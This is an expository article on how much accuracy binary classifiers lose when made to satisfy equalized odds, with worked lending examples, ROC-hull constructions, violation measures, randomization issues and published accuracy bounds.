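# The accuracy cost of equalized odds in classifiers

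## What equalized odds requires and how its cost is measured

Equalized odds, or separation, is a fairness criterion for binary classifiers. A classifier meets it when its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same across groups, such as races or sexes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) brought the criterion into machine learning under its present name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trace the debate over unequal error rates back to the 1950s.

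A classifier optimized only for accuracy will usually violate equalized odds. Making it satisfy the criterion then means giving up some correct decisions. The number given up depends heavily on the data, and also on what one counts as a loss.

### A classifier and its errors

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Software gives each applicant a score that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. The score and the threshold together make a classifier. Suppose also that we eventually learn whether each applicant would have repaid, including those the lender refused. The counts below are invented.

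| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 320 | 760 | 1,080 |
| Base rate | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 10% |
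| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 84% |

The four rows of counts form the confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, here the people who would repay. The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of those people whom the classifier approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that turn out right. It follows from the other three numbers, by a formula that Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, take as their starting point:

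accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

For both groups together that is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.84.

Either outcome can be labeled "positive." The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that people who predict loan default often call default the positive case, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative and causes a good deal of confusion.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the lender approves more people who would repay and more who would not. If the lender plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, the points trace the ROC curve of the score. The area under the curve is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Each group has its own ROC curve. In the table, group A is at the point (0.20, 0.80) and group B is at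 (0.05, 0.60).

### The criterion and its weaker half

Equalized odds requires every group to sit at the same point. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the decision and G for the group. Then for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. If both hold, then once you know whether someone would repay, knowing their group doesn't help you predict the decision they got. The lender's classifier violates both requirements. It refuses 40% of the good borrowers in group B but only 20% in group A, and it approves defaulters from group A at four times the rate of defaulters from group B.

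This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. Few members of group B repay, so the group's scores cluster low and fewer of its good borrowers meet a threshold shared by both groups. *Classification* explains that the most accurate predictor will generally have different error rates across groups when their base rates differ. Critics object that equalizing the error rates in that case makes predictions for some group worse than they could be. The chapter replies that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that reporting them gives decision makers a reason to collect better data.

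Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 half of the requirement. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the approval rates among people who would default may differ. Every classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so the highest accuracy possible under equal opportunity is at least as high as under equalized odds.

Checking either rule requires only three columns of data (group, true label and decision), so an outsider can audit a score without knowing how it is computed. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which these columns have exactly the same statistics. In one, the best score depends on group membership itself, while in the other it uses only a directly relevant feature such as wealth. No test based on these columns alone can distinguish the two situations.

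### Measuring a violation

Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers measure how far a classifier is from it. The violation is the largest gap in TPR or FPR between any two groups. In the lender's table the gaps are 0.20 and 0.15, so the violation is 0.20. A classifier approximately meets equalized odds, with tolerance r, when its violation is at most r. Cruz and Hardt use this measure, as do Zhong and Tandon, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). Zhong and Tandon call the tolerance a fairness budget.

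Researchers measure departures from equalized odds in different ways. *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models* (2023) adds the gaps between groups in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), and calls the sum the "equalized odds difference". In Fairlearn, a widely used Python library, the function of the same name returns the larger gap by default and the mean of the two on request. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (2022) plots accuracy against the mean. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) defines the maximum, the sum and a root mean square. Fairlearn also offers a ratio, which divides the smallest TPR by the largest, does the same for FPR, and keeps the lower result, so that 1 means equality. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much group membership reveals about the decision once the true label is known.

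Here are all of these for the lender's classifier and for a variant that treats group B identically but is slightly worse for group A, where its TPR is 78% and its FPR is 23%.

| Measure | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Sum of gaps | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Mean of gaps | 0.175 | 0.18 |
| Root mean square | 0.177 | 0.18 |
| Ratio (1 is equality) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.033 bits | 0.038 bits |

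The variant is the fairer classifier by the larger gap but the less fair one by every other row. These numbers are invented, but *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) used published results for real algorithms to show that differences, ratios and a measure based on sample size can rank those algorithms differently for bias.

A curve of accuracy against one measure of violation therefore can't be overlaid on a curve drawn against another. For two groups, some conversions can be bounded. The larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps lies between their mean and twice their mean, so a point plotted at a mean of 0.10 could have a larger gap anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20. A ratio can't be converted to a gap without the underlying rates. Rates of 1% and 4% have the same ratio as rates of 20% and 80%, 0.25, but the first gap is 0.03 and the second is 0.60.

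One common measure has a worse defect, which is that opposite gaps can cancel. The library AIF360 averages the gaps with their signs attached, and according to its documentation, zero indicates equality of odds. Suppose group B had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, against 80% and 20% for group A. The signed gaps would be +0.15 and −0.15, which average to zero. Gaps cancel this way only when the classifier does better for one group on both kinds of error, which is one of the most important patterns to detect. A developer raised the problem in Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, a discussion of a proposed code change, and Fairlearn takes absolute values before averaging.

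### The frontier and the accuracy cost

The frontier is a curve that shows, for each tolerance r, the highest accuracy of any classifier whose violation of equalized odds is at most r. The accuracy cost at r is the highest accuracy without the constraint minus the frontier's value at r, in percentage points. If the best unconstrained classifier scores 84% and the best with a violation of at most 0.05 scores 81%, the cost at that tolerance is 3 points.

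The frontier can't fall as r grows, because a looser tolerance only adds candidates. If coin flips are allowed, a fair coin can choose between two classifiers for each applicant. The accuracy is then the average of their accuracies, and the violation is at most the average of their violations, so the frontier never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Each further cut in the violation therefore loses at least as much accuracy as the last cut of the same size. Xu proves the corresponding result for mutual information, and found an extreme example in a standard bank dataset of about 45,000 records. Tolerance matters most on data like this, where removing most of the violation lost little accuracy and removing the last of it lost a lot.

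A measured frontier is based only on models that someone has trained, because nobody can search all classifiers. Cruz and Hardt identify two errors that have confused comparisons of fairness methods. Some comparisons use base models of different quality, so a better base model is mistaken for a better fairness method. Others compare a method that reaches exact equality with one that only gets close.

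Developers can make a classifier fairer before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data so that a model trained on them comes out fairer. In-processing changes the training itself, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal error rates. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group and sometimes by randomizing some decisions. The choice of method affects how close a developer gets to the frontier but does not move the frontier. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove this for fairness scores built on one rate at a time, such as the TPR gap. The basic reason, that the best possible decision rule is the same however a developer arrives at it, also applies to equalized odds.

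### Two solutions that always exist

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly on any data, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues emphasized this because the main rival criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates and so rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B would repay a loan, a perfect lender would approve 60% of A and 20% of B. Equalized odds allows this with no loss of accuracy, so it reduces accuracy only when prediction is imperfect.

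A classifier that makes the same decision for everyone also satisfies equalized odds. If it refuses everyone, the true positive and false positive rates are 0 in both groups, and if it approves everyone, they are 1. Such a classifier is useless to a lender, but it limits the accuracy cost to the gap between the best model's accuracy and that of always predicting the more common label. Refusing all 2,000 applicants is right 60% of the time, so if the lender's 84% is the best available accuracy, the cost is at most 24 percentage points. The decision has to be the same for both groups. Approving all of group A and refusing all of group B would be right 70% of the time, but the violation would be 1, the largest possible.

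*Classification* gives the example of a predictor that always predicts a person will not die in traffic next year, which is nearly always right but has no value. If only 2% of cases are positive, always predicting negative is 98% accurate and satisfies equalized odds. Imposing equalized odds therefore cannot lower accuracy by more than 2 points, even if it removes everything useful the model did. A small loss of accuracy on rare outcomes is weak evidence that the model lost little of its usefulness.

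### When accuracy is the wrong yardstick

Accuracy counts refusing a good borrower and approving a defaulter as equally bad, but few decision makers do. Wilms and Heitz assign a payoff to each cell of the confusion matrix. In their worked example, a correct yes earns 1, a wrong yes loses 0.5 and a no earns nothing. With those payoffs, the lender's classifier earns 600 − 60 = 540. Refusing everyone earns 0 and approving everyone earns 800 − 600 = 200, so the better constant decision is now to approve. The best threshold also falls, from a repayment probability of one half to one third. Equalized odds can therefore reduce profit and accuracy by very different amounts on the same data, because the two reductions are measured from different starting classifiers and weight mistakes differently.

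Programmes with a fixed number of places need another measure. Suppose a training scheme has 100 places for the same 2,000 people, 40% of whom would benefit. The organisers want high precision, meaning that a large share of those selected are truly positive, in this case people who would benefit. If equalizing error rates lowers precision from 90% to 80%, ten more places go to the wrong people. Accuracy over the whole population falls by just one point, from 64% to 63%, because each of those places adds two errors among 2,000 decisions. The organisers can't satisfy equalized odds by making the same decision for everyone, because they have exactly 100 places to fill. They can do so with a lottery that gives everyone a 5% chance, with an expected precision equal to the base rate of 40%. Equalized odds therefore lowers precision by at most 50 points from the original 90%.

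## Exact and approximate equalized odds worked through for two groups

Hardt and colleagues described how a developer with a trained score and a record of outcomes can find the most accurate equalized-odds classifier by drawing a diagram. The diagram also shows why equalized odds lowers accuracy on some data but not on other data.

### Finding the best exact solution

Each group has its own ROC curve, and a single threshold puts the group at one point on it. The lender can also use two thresholds and pick between them by a coin flip for each applicant. If the strict threshold gives the group an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.6, and the lenient one puts it at (0.4, 0.9), a fair coin puts it halfway between, at (0.25, 0.75). By weighting the coin, the lender can reach any other point on the line between the two. The points the lender can reach this way make up the group's ROC hull, which is the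 region between the curve, with straight lines bridging any dents, and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where decisions are no better than chance.

The coin only affects applicants who score between the two thresholds. Anyone above the upper threshold passes and anyone below the lower one fails, however the coin lands.

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same FPR and TPR, so the exact solutions are the points that lie in all the groups' hulls. At any given FPR, the highest TPR that all groups can share is the lowest of their best TPRs. The group that the score predicts worst at that FPR therefore sets the limit, and the other groups' TPRs must be lowered to match. If two curves cross, a different group sets the limit on each side of the crossing.

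The developer must now choose the best point on the upper edge of this overlap. By the accuracy formula, an extra point of FPR lowers accuracy unless it brings at least (1 − π)/π extra points of TPR, where π is the base rate of the whole population. The developer therefore moves up the edge from (0, 0) for as long as its slope exceeds this ratio, then stops. If a bad loan costs more than a missed good one, the same method works with a different required slope.

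Finally, the developer works out how each group reaches the chosen point. A group whose curve passes through the point needs one threshold, while a group whose curve runs above it needs to choose randomly between two thresholds. Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the TPRs have to match. Each group can then stay on its own curve, and if the curves are continuous, no decisions need to be randomized.

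### Allowing a tolerance

With a tolerance r, the groups no longer have to share a point. They only have to be close, and the developer must choose a separate point for each. Cruz and Hardt wrote this as a linear programme, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. For each group s, the unknowns are its false positive rate f_s and its true positive rate t_s. The programme minimizes

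cost of a false positive × (1 − π) × f + cost of a false negative × π × (1 − t)

subject to three conditions:

- (f_s, t_s) lies in the ROC hull of group s.
- |f_a − f_b| ≤ r and |t_a − t_b| ≤ r for every pair of groups a and b.
- f is the average of the f_s, weighted by each group's share of the true negatives, and t is the average of the t_s, weighted by each group's share of the true positives.

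Setting both costs to 1 makes this the same as maximizing accuracy. The problem is linear because the ROC hull of a finite dataset is a polygon, and each side gives a linear inequality. At r = 0, the two groups' points coincide and the programme returns the solution for exact equalized odds. Solving it for a range of r values traces the frontier for that score.

Popular fairness software offered only exact equalized odds, so Cruz and Hardt released their approximate version as a Python package, error-parity, which they also used in large experiments on census data. In the example they plot, a tolerance of 0.05 is enough to remove the coin flips, because every group's best point then lies on the edge of its own hull.

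### One group is harder to predict

Two groups are the same size, and each has a base rate of 0.5. The developer has a yes-or-no classifier with no underlying score, so each group has a single operating point. Group A has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.9. Group B's rates are 0.3 and 0.7. The classifier is right for 90% of A and 70% of B, or 80% overall. Both rates differ by 0.2 between the groups, so the equalized odds violation is 0.2.

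B's hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.3, 0.7) and (1, 1). It lies entirely inside A's hull, so it is also the overlap, and its most accurate point is the one B already occupies. B's decisions stay as they are. A has to move from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.7), and the developer can do that by reversing a random quarter of A's decisions:

TPR = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

FPR = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

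Both groups now have an accuracy of 70%. Overall accuracy has fallen by 10 points, and no one in B gets a better decision as a result.

Allowing a tolerance r recovers some of the lost accuracy. Group A can then operate at (0.3 − r, 0.7 + r), where its accuracy is 0.70 + r. Since A is half the population, overall accuracy is 0.70 + r/2, up to 0.80 at r = 0.2. No classifier built from these decisions does better, because B's accuracy can't exceed 0.70 and, with base rates of one half, A's can exceed B's by at most r.

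Exact equality lowers A's accuracy by 20 points and leaves B's unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 20 points times A's share of the population. The drop is 18 points if A's share is 90% and 2 points if it is 10%. Equalized odds therefore lowers overall accuracy most when the badly predicted group, B, is a small minority.

Critics object that equalized odds makes predictions worse for some group, and it does here. Hardt and colleagues defend the criterion as an incentive to collect better data. Suppose A is 90% of the population and the developer could collect better data on B, moving it to (0.2, 0.8). This would raise overall accuracy by 1 point without a fairness rule, but by 10 points under exact equalized odds, because A's accuracy could rise too. The defence works only if better prediction for B is possible. If the outcome really is less predictable in B, the rule keeps overall accuracy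 lower and neither group benefits.

### Base rates differ

Now suppose the score ranks people equally well in both groups. The groups share one ROC curve, made of straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6), then to (0.4, 0.9), then to (1, 1). They are again the same size, but the base rate is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B.

Along the middle of the curve, each extra point of FPR brings one extra point of TPR. Whether this raises accuracy depends on the base rate. Among 1,000 people in A, raising both rates by 10 points approves 70 more positives and 30 more negatives, a net gain of 40 correct decisions. Among 1,000 people in B, the same change approves 30 more positives and 70 more negatives, a net loss of 40. The most accurate point is therefore (0.4, 0.9) for A and (0.1, 0.6) for B. At these points, each group has an accuracy of 81%, and the equalized odds violation is 0.3.

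Exact equalized odds requires both groups to operate at the same point. Every shared point on the middle stretch gives an overall accuracy of 0.75, which is 0.06 lower than without the constraint. With tolerance r, the groups' points can be r apart on that stretch, and accuracy is 0.75 + 0.2r, reaching 0.81 at r = 0.3.

However, the common points divide the loss differently between the groups. At (0.1, 0.6), B keeps its 81% and A falls to 69%. At (0.4, 0.9) the figures swap, and halfway between these points both groups get 75%. Neither equalized odds nor overall accuracy gives the developer a reason to prefer any of these points over the others.

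If the groups differ in size, the most accurate common point is the one that is best for the larger group, and the accuracy loss is the smaller group's share times 12 points. With a 10% minority, the loss falls to 1.2 points. When the minority was harder to predict, the loss was 18 points. A group's small size is therefore little help in estimating the loss unless one also knows why its error rates differ. In real datasets, the cause is usually a mix of unequal predictability and unequal base rates.

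Exact equality doesn't require coin flips here, since both groups can reach (0.1, 0.6) with one threshold each. Hardt and colleagues count groups' ROC curves as matching when they trace the same curve, even if the groups reach a given point at different thresholds. When the curves match, plain thresholds can always achieve exact equality, but doing so may still reduce accuracy.

One of the two indistinguishable situations that Hardt and colleagues constructed is a good check on this. The base rates are about 88% and 12%, and in both groups a feature follows a bell curve centred on +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The ideal score adds a bonus for belonging to the high-base-rate group. Its ROC curves are the same for both groups, but the calculated accuracy still falls from 92.0% to 84.1% under the constraint, a loss of 7.9 points.

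In these cases, the classifier loses the use of group membership as evidence. In the example with the shared curve, a lender who ignored the groups would also get 75%, provided each threshold put both groups at the same point. Xu proves a general version, with utility measured as mutual information. If the features are related to group membership only through the true label, and every label occurs in every group, exact separation limits a classifier to the best utility available without knowing the group.

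Equalized odds does not reduce accuracy when every group's most accurate unconstrained point is already the same. Equal base rates and a shared curve guarantee this, as does perfect prediction. It can also happen when base rates differ, if the curve has a sharp corner. On the curve above, accuracy is highest at (0.4, 0.9) for both a group with a base rate of 0.7 and one with a base rate of 0.55, so the most accurate classifier already satisfies equalized odds.

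### Why the last cuts cost the most

In both examples, accuracy falls along a straight line as the tolerance shrinks. Other data give a curve, which must be concave if the developer may randomize between classifiers. The fair-coin argument for this also works with a weighted coin. Let F(r) be the frontier's value at tolerance r. For each person, the developer uses the best classifier at r₁ with probability λ and the best one at r₂ otherwise.

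Accuracy is then λF(r₁) + (1 − λ)F(r₂). If the gap between two groups was x under one classifier and y under the other, its size is now |λx + (1 − λ)y|, which is at most λ|x| + (1 − λ)|y|. The violation is therefore at most λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂. The best classifier at that tolerance is at least as good as this mixture, so

F(λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂) ≥ λF(r₁) + (1 − λ)F(r₂).

That inequality is the definition of a concave function, and it is why equal cuts never get cheaper as the violation shrinks.

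*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) uses the same mixing argument for a single fairness measure. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* for any measure that is linear in the classifier's decisions. The larger of two absolute gaps isn't linear, but its value for a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its values for the classifiers being mixed, so the argument still works.

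Xu points out that the frontier can have a quite different shape without coin flips. For the earlier classifier, which is right for 90% of A and 70% of B, a developer who may not randomize can equalize the groups exactly only by approving everyone or refusing everyone, and both give 50% accuracy. Accuracy stays at 50% for every tolerance below 0.2, then jumps to 80% at 0.2. With coin flips, the exact solution reaches 70%.

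For the same reason, when a measured frontier has a dent, mixing two of the trained models would usually beat the models between them on the frontier.

Real scores often have smooth ROC curves, in which case the first reductions in the error-rate gap between groups sacrifice almost no accuracy. The most accurate threshold is the score at which a person is equally likely to be positive or negative. Reversing a decision exactly at that threshold doesn't change expected accuracy, and reversing one slightly further away lowers accuracy slightly. A larger shift in the threshold reverses more decisions, and the average reversal loses more accuracy. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the shift, while the error rates change roughly in proportion to it.

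A smooth version of the example with unequal base rates shows the effect. Suppose that at a cutoff c the TPR is 1 − c² and the FPR is (1 − c)² in both groups, and the base rates are again 0.7 and 0.3. Putting these into the accuracy formula gives

accuracy in A = 0.79 − (c − 0.3)²

accuracy in B = 0.79 − (c − 0.7)²

The most accurate cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.7, which give a violation of 0.4. Moving both cutoffs a distance s towards 0.5 cuts the violation by 2s and lowers accuracy by only s². The frontier for an allowed violation r is therefore 0.79 − (0.4 − r)²/4. Here it is beside the other two frontiers.

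| Violation allowed | One group harder to predict | Base rates differ, straight-sided curve | Base rates differ, smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 81% | 79.00% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 81% | 78.75% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 79% | 78.00% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 77% | 76.75% |
| 0 | 70% | 75% | 75.00% |

On the smooth curve, the first 0.1 reduction in the violation lowers accuracy by 0.25 points, and the last lowers it by 1.75 points, seven times as much. Halving the violation lowers accuracy by 1 point, compared with 4 points for exact equality. Stopping at a violation of 0.05 instead of zero avoids almost a quarter of that 4-point loss.

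Smooth curves don't always keep the accuracy loss small for the first reductions in the gap. Suppose two groups have equal base rates and smooth curves, but one group does better on both kinds of error by the same margin. Raising its threshold brings its TPR down towards the other group's, but also lowers its FPR, which was already the lower of the two, so the TPR gap narrows while the FPR gap widens. Moving the other group's threshold has the same problem. Only coin flips reduce the larger gap, and the accuracy loss is proportional to the reduction from the start.

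### Coin flips and the people who face them

A bank or a court may be unwilling to make decisions at random, so it matters whether a deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds exactly. Tang and Zhang (2022) worked out when this is possible in *Attainability and Optimality*. Unless the classifier gives everyone the same decision, it must make both decisions in every group. In addition, among people with the same true label, the feature values that lead to approval must have the same total probability in each group.

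An example with two groups and one yes-or-no feature illustrates the condition. In one case, 30% of negatives and 80% of positives in the first group have the feature, compared with 70% and 20% in the second. Approving people with the feature in the first group and people without it in the second gives both groups a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.8, written (0.3, 0.8). If the first group's shares are instead 40% and 60%, deterministic rules that use the feature can give that group only (0.4, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.4), and the second group only (0.3, 0.8) or (0.7, 0.2). The only deterministic rules that equalize the rates are then approving everyone and rejecting everyone.

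Tang and Zhang simulated 500 people from the case that has no deterministic solution. Plain logistic regression was 71% accurate with a violation of 1.0, the worst possible. A deterministic fairness method was 55% accurate with a violation of 0.34, and a randomized one was 54% accurate with a violation of 0.03. The randomized method had a much smaller violation at nearly the same accuracy, but the deterministic method was far from the best deterministic rule. Using the feature in opposite directions in the two groups would give 65% accuracy with a violation of 0.20. Logistic regression can't represent that rule unless the developer adds an interaction term between group and feature. The randomized method could also have done better, since the ROC-hull construction gives 60% accuracy at exact equality.

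If the starting classifier beats chance in every group, randomization can always achieve exact equalized odds non-trivially. Tang and Zhang prove this geometrically. Each group's hull contains a triangle above the diagonal, and these triangles must overlap because they all have the diagonal as a side.

The features partly determine how often the coin flip is unavoidable. Zeng and colleagues find that the best fair classifier needs careful randomization when a noticeable share of people sit exactly on the decision boundary, as can happen with discrete features. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) breaks such ties by adding random noise to the scores. According to *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), a developer who insists on a deterministic rule may have to accept lower accuracy or a mild fairness violation,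 although the randomized classifier in that paper is already close to deterministic.

If the records include an irrelevant detail that varies finely, such as the second at which an application arrived, a deterministic rule can use it in place of a coin flip. The decisions are then reproducible, but as arbitrary as if they had been made by coin flip.

When accuracy is the only goal, the most accurate classifier doesn't need to randomize its decisions. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, show that a fairness constraint can change this. In their example, the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity (equal approval rates) are right half the time, while a randomized one can reach 62.5% accuracy.

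Only some groups are subject to the coin flips. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, computed the exact solution for US credit scores in four racial groups and for COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The table gives the band of scores where the decision is random. Applicants above the band always get the loan, and defendants above it always get the high-risk label.

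| Data and group | Band decided by chance | Chance of a positive decision in the band |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, white | 25 to 50 | 50% |
| Credit, Black | 23.5 to 85 | 97.2% |
| Credit, Asian | 35.5 to 49 | 72.8% |
| Credit, Hispanic | none (threshold 30) | – |
| COMPAS, white men | 24 to 41 | 11.6% |
| COMPAS, white women | 7 to 37 | 4.8% |
| COMPAS, Black women | 35 to 58 | 93.0% |
| COMPAS, Black men | none (threshold 48) | – |

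In each dataset, the group with the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point keeps a fixed threshold, and decisions for the other groups are partly randomized so that their true and false positive rates match that group's. Some of the results are hard to defend to the people involved. A white applicant with a credit score of 25 has the same 50% chance of approval as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, though the risk of default is only 1.03 times that at 25. A Black applicant with a score of 84 has a 2.8% chance of being refused at random.

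Small and colleagues replace the flat lottery with a chance of approval that rises with the score. Depending on the curve, the white applicant at 49.5 becomes 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25. Accuracy in the credit data changes by less than 0.02 percentage points, because a group's accuracy depends only on its base rate, TPR and FPR, and equalized odds has already fixed the last two. The rising curves remove the sudden jumps in the chance of approval, but they can put more people into the lottery. For white applicants, the simplest curve widens the lottery's score range from 25–50 to 9.5–52.

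Repeated applications are another weakness. Agarwal and Deshpande mention that a randomized classifier can give the same person different answers at different times, and Tang and Zhang describe how an applicant could exploit this by asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves. If each attempt has a 50% chance, at least one of three succeeds 87.5% of the time. If everyone in the band keeps applying until approved, the lower threshold alone determines who is approved, and equalized odds no longer holds. A bank can prevent this by drawing once per person and keeping the result, but it has to recognize when a second application comes from the same person.

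### When the score is imperfect

The analysis so far finds the best fair classifier that can be built from a given score. A different score might allow a better classifier, so the developer also wants to know how much accuracy they lose by using a mediocre score.

The ideal score is the true probability of a positive label given everything known about a person, including group membership. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best possible equalized-odds classifier needs only this score and the person's group. Once the true probability is known, the other features carry no further information about the label, so swapping one person's features for those of someone in the same group with the same probability leaves every error rate unchanged on average.

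Nobody has the ideal score, so they also prove a near-optimality theorem. It measures the distance between an actual score and the ideal one by the conditional Kolmogorov distance. To compute it, take one group and one true label, pick a threshold, and compare the share of those people above the threshold under each score. The distance d is the largest difference over all groups, labels and thresholds. Put another way, no group's TPR or FPR differs by more than d when the same threshold is applied to both scores. The theorem then states that the best equalized-odds classifier built from the actual score satisfies

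expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss of any equalized-odds classifier + 2√2 × d.

In the proof, both coordinates of a point can move by at most d, so each group's actual hull contains a point within √2 × d of the ideal solution. Hardt and colleagues then find a point common to all the hulls within 2d of it. Moving by 2d changes the expected loss by at most √2 times that distance, or 2√2 × d.

The guarantee limits the loss to 2.8 points when d = 0.01 and to 14 points when d = 0.05, which is too loose to be very useful. For plain accuracy, a shorter argument gives a tighter bound. If the ideal solution is at (f, t), every group can reach (f + d, t − d) with the actual score, because its hull already contains a point that is at least as good on both errors. (If the point falls below the diagonal, a lottery that ignores the score does at least as well.) Moving there lowers accuracy by exactly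 d, so the loss is at most 1 point when d = 0.01.

The theorem compares fair classifiers only with each other, so it does not limit the accuracy lost by requiring equalized odds, which can be large even with the ideal score. It also assumes that the developer knows the error rates exactly, but in practice the developer estimates them from a finite sample. The developer also cannot measure d directly, because the ideal score is unknown.

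Accuracy falls much more if developers keep only the yes-or-no decisions and discard the score. In the example with the shared straight-sided curve, the decisions alone put A at (0.4, 0.9) and B at (0.1, 0.6). The two triangular hulls then overlap only up to about (0.31, 0.69), where accuracy is 69%. Accuracy was 75% with the full score, so discarding it nearly doubles the accuracy loss, from 6 points to almost 12. Tang and Zhang prove that training with the constraint built in is always at least as good as adjusting finished yes-or-no decisions. Their result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, because that theorem starts from the score.

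## Upper limits on accuracy, tested on three datasets

The ROC-hull construction depends on one score, so the accuracy loss it gives could come from the method rather than the data. To tell which, researchers look for upper limits on the accuracy any classifier can reach at a given level of equalized-odds violation. These limits are informative only if they are close to the highest achievable accuracy, and some published ones are not.

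### Total variation distance

Zhong and Tandon built their ceiling from the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

d(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

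Let P₁ be the distribution of the features among positives and P₀ their distribution among negatives. A classifier that makes no random choices approves a fixed set S of feature values. Its TPR is P₁(S) and its FPR is P₀(S), so the distance d(P₁, P₀) is the largest value of TPR minus FPR that any classifier can reach. On a ROC plot, it is the greatest height of the ideal score's curve above the diagonal. If the developer has only one yes-or-no feature, which 80% of positives and 30% of negatives have, the distance is 0.5.

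Write α for the base rate of the whole population, which the previous section called π. With no fairness rule at all, Zhong and Tandon prove that

accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − α) × d(P₁, P₀).

The first term is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, and the second is the most that the features can add to it. The best classifier reaches this upper limit when α is 0.5 but usually falls short of it at other base rates.

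### The ceiling under equalized odds

Now divide the population into groups a and b, where group a's share is β. Let d_a and d_b be the distances between positives and negatives within each group. Any classifier whose violation is at most r then satisfies

accuracy ≤ max(α, 1 − α) + the smaller of L₁ and L₂, where

- L₁ = min(α, 1 − α) × d_b + βr
- L₂ = min(α, 1 − α) × d_a + (1 − β)r

At r = 0, the group with the smaller distance sets the ceiling.

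To see why the slopes are group shares, suppose group a had group b's TPR and FPR. Group a's actual rates can each be better than these by at most r, so its members are each at most r more likely to get a correct decision. Across the whole population, this adds at most βr to accuracy.

The proof puts this into symbols. Let η be group a's share of the positives and γ its share of the negatives. The accuracy formula can be written as

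accuracy = (1 − α) + αt − (1 − α)f,

where t and f are the overall TPR and FPR. Since t = ηt_a + (1 − η)t_b and t_a ≤ t_b + r, we have t ≤ t_b + ηr. In the same way, f ≥ f_b − γr. Substituting both gives

accuracy ≤ (1 − α) + αt_b − (1 − α)f_b + [αη + (1 − α)γ]r.

The bracket adds the positives and negatives in group a, as shares of the population, so it equals β. If α is at most one half, replacing (1 − α)f_b with the smaller quantity αf_b can only raise the right-hand side. This leaves α(t_b − f_b), which is at most αd_b, and gives L₁. If α is above one half, the same argument works with the labels swapped. Swapping the groups gives L₂.

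The ceiling is exact in the earlier example where one group was harder to predict. Group A was at (0.1, 0.9) and group B at (0.3, 0.7), so the distances are 0.8 and 0.4, while α and β are both 0.5. The lower line is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5r = 0.70 + 0.5r, which is the frontier we found before. It meets the unconstrained ceiling of 0.80 at r = 0.2.

The ceiling is looser in the example with unequal base rates and a shared, straight-sided curve. Both distances are 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.75 + 0.5r, while the best possible accuracy is 0.75 + 0.2r. The two agree at r = 0, but at r = 0.1 the ceiling is 80% and the best possible accuracy is 77%. The gap arises because the proof allows one group to beat the other by r on both kinds of error at once, while on a shared curve a group can only raise its TPR by raising its FPR too.

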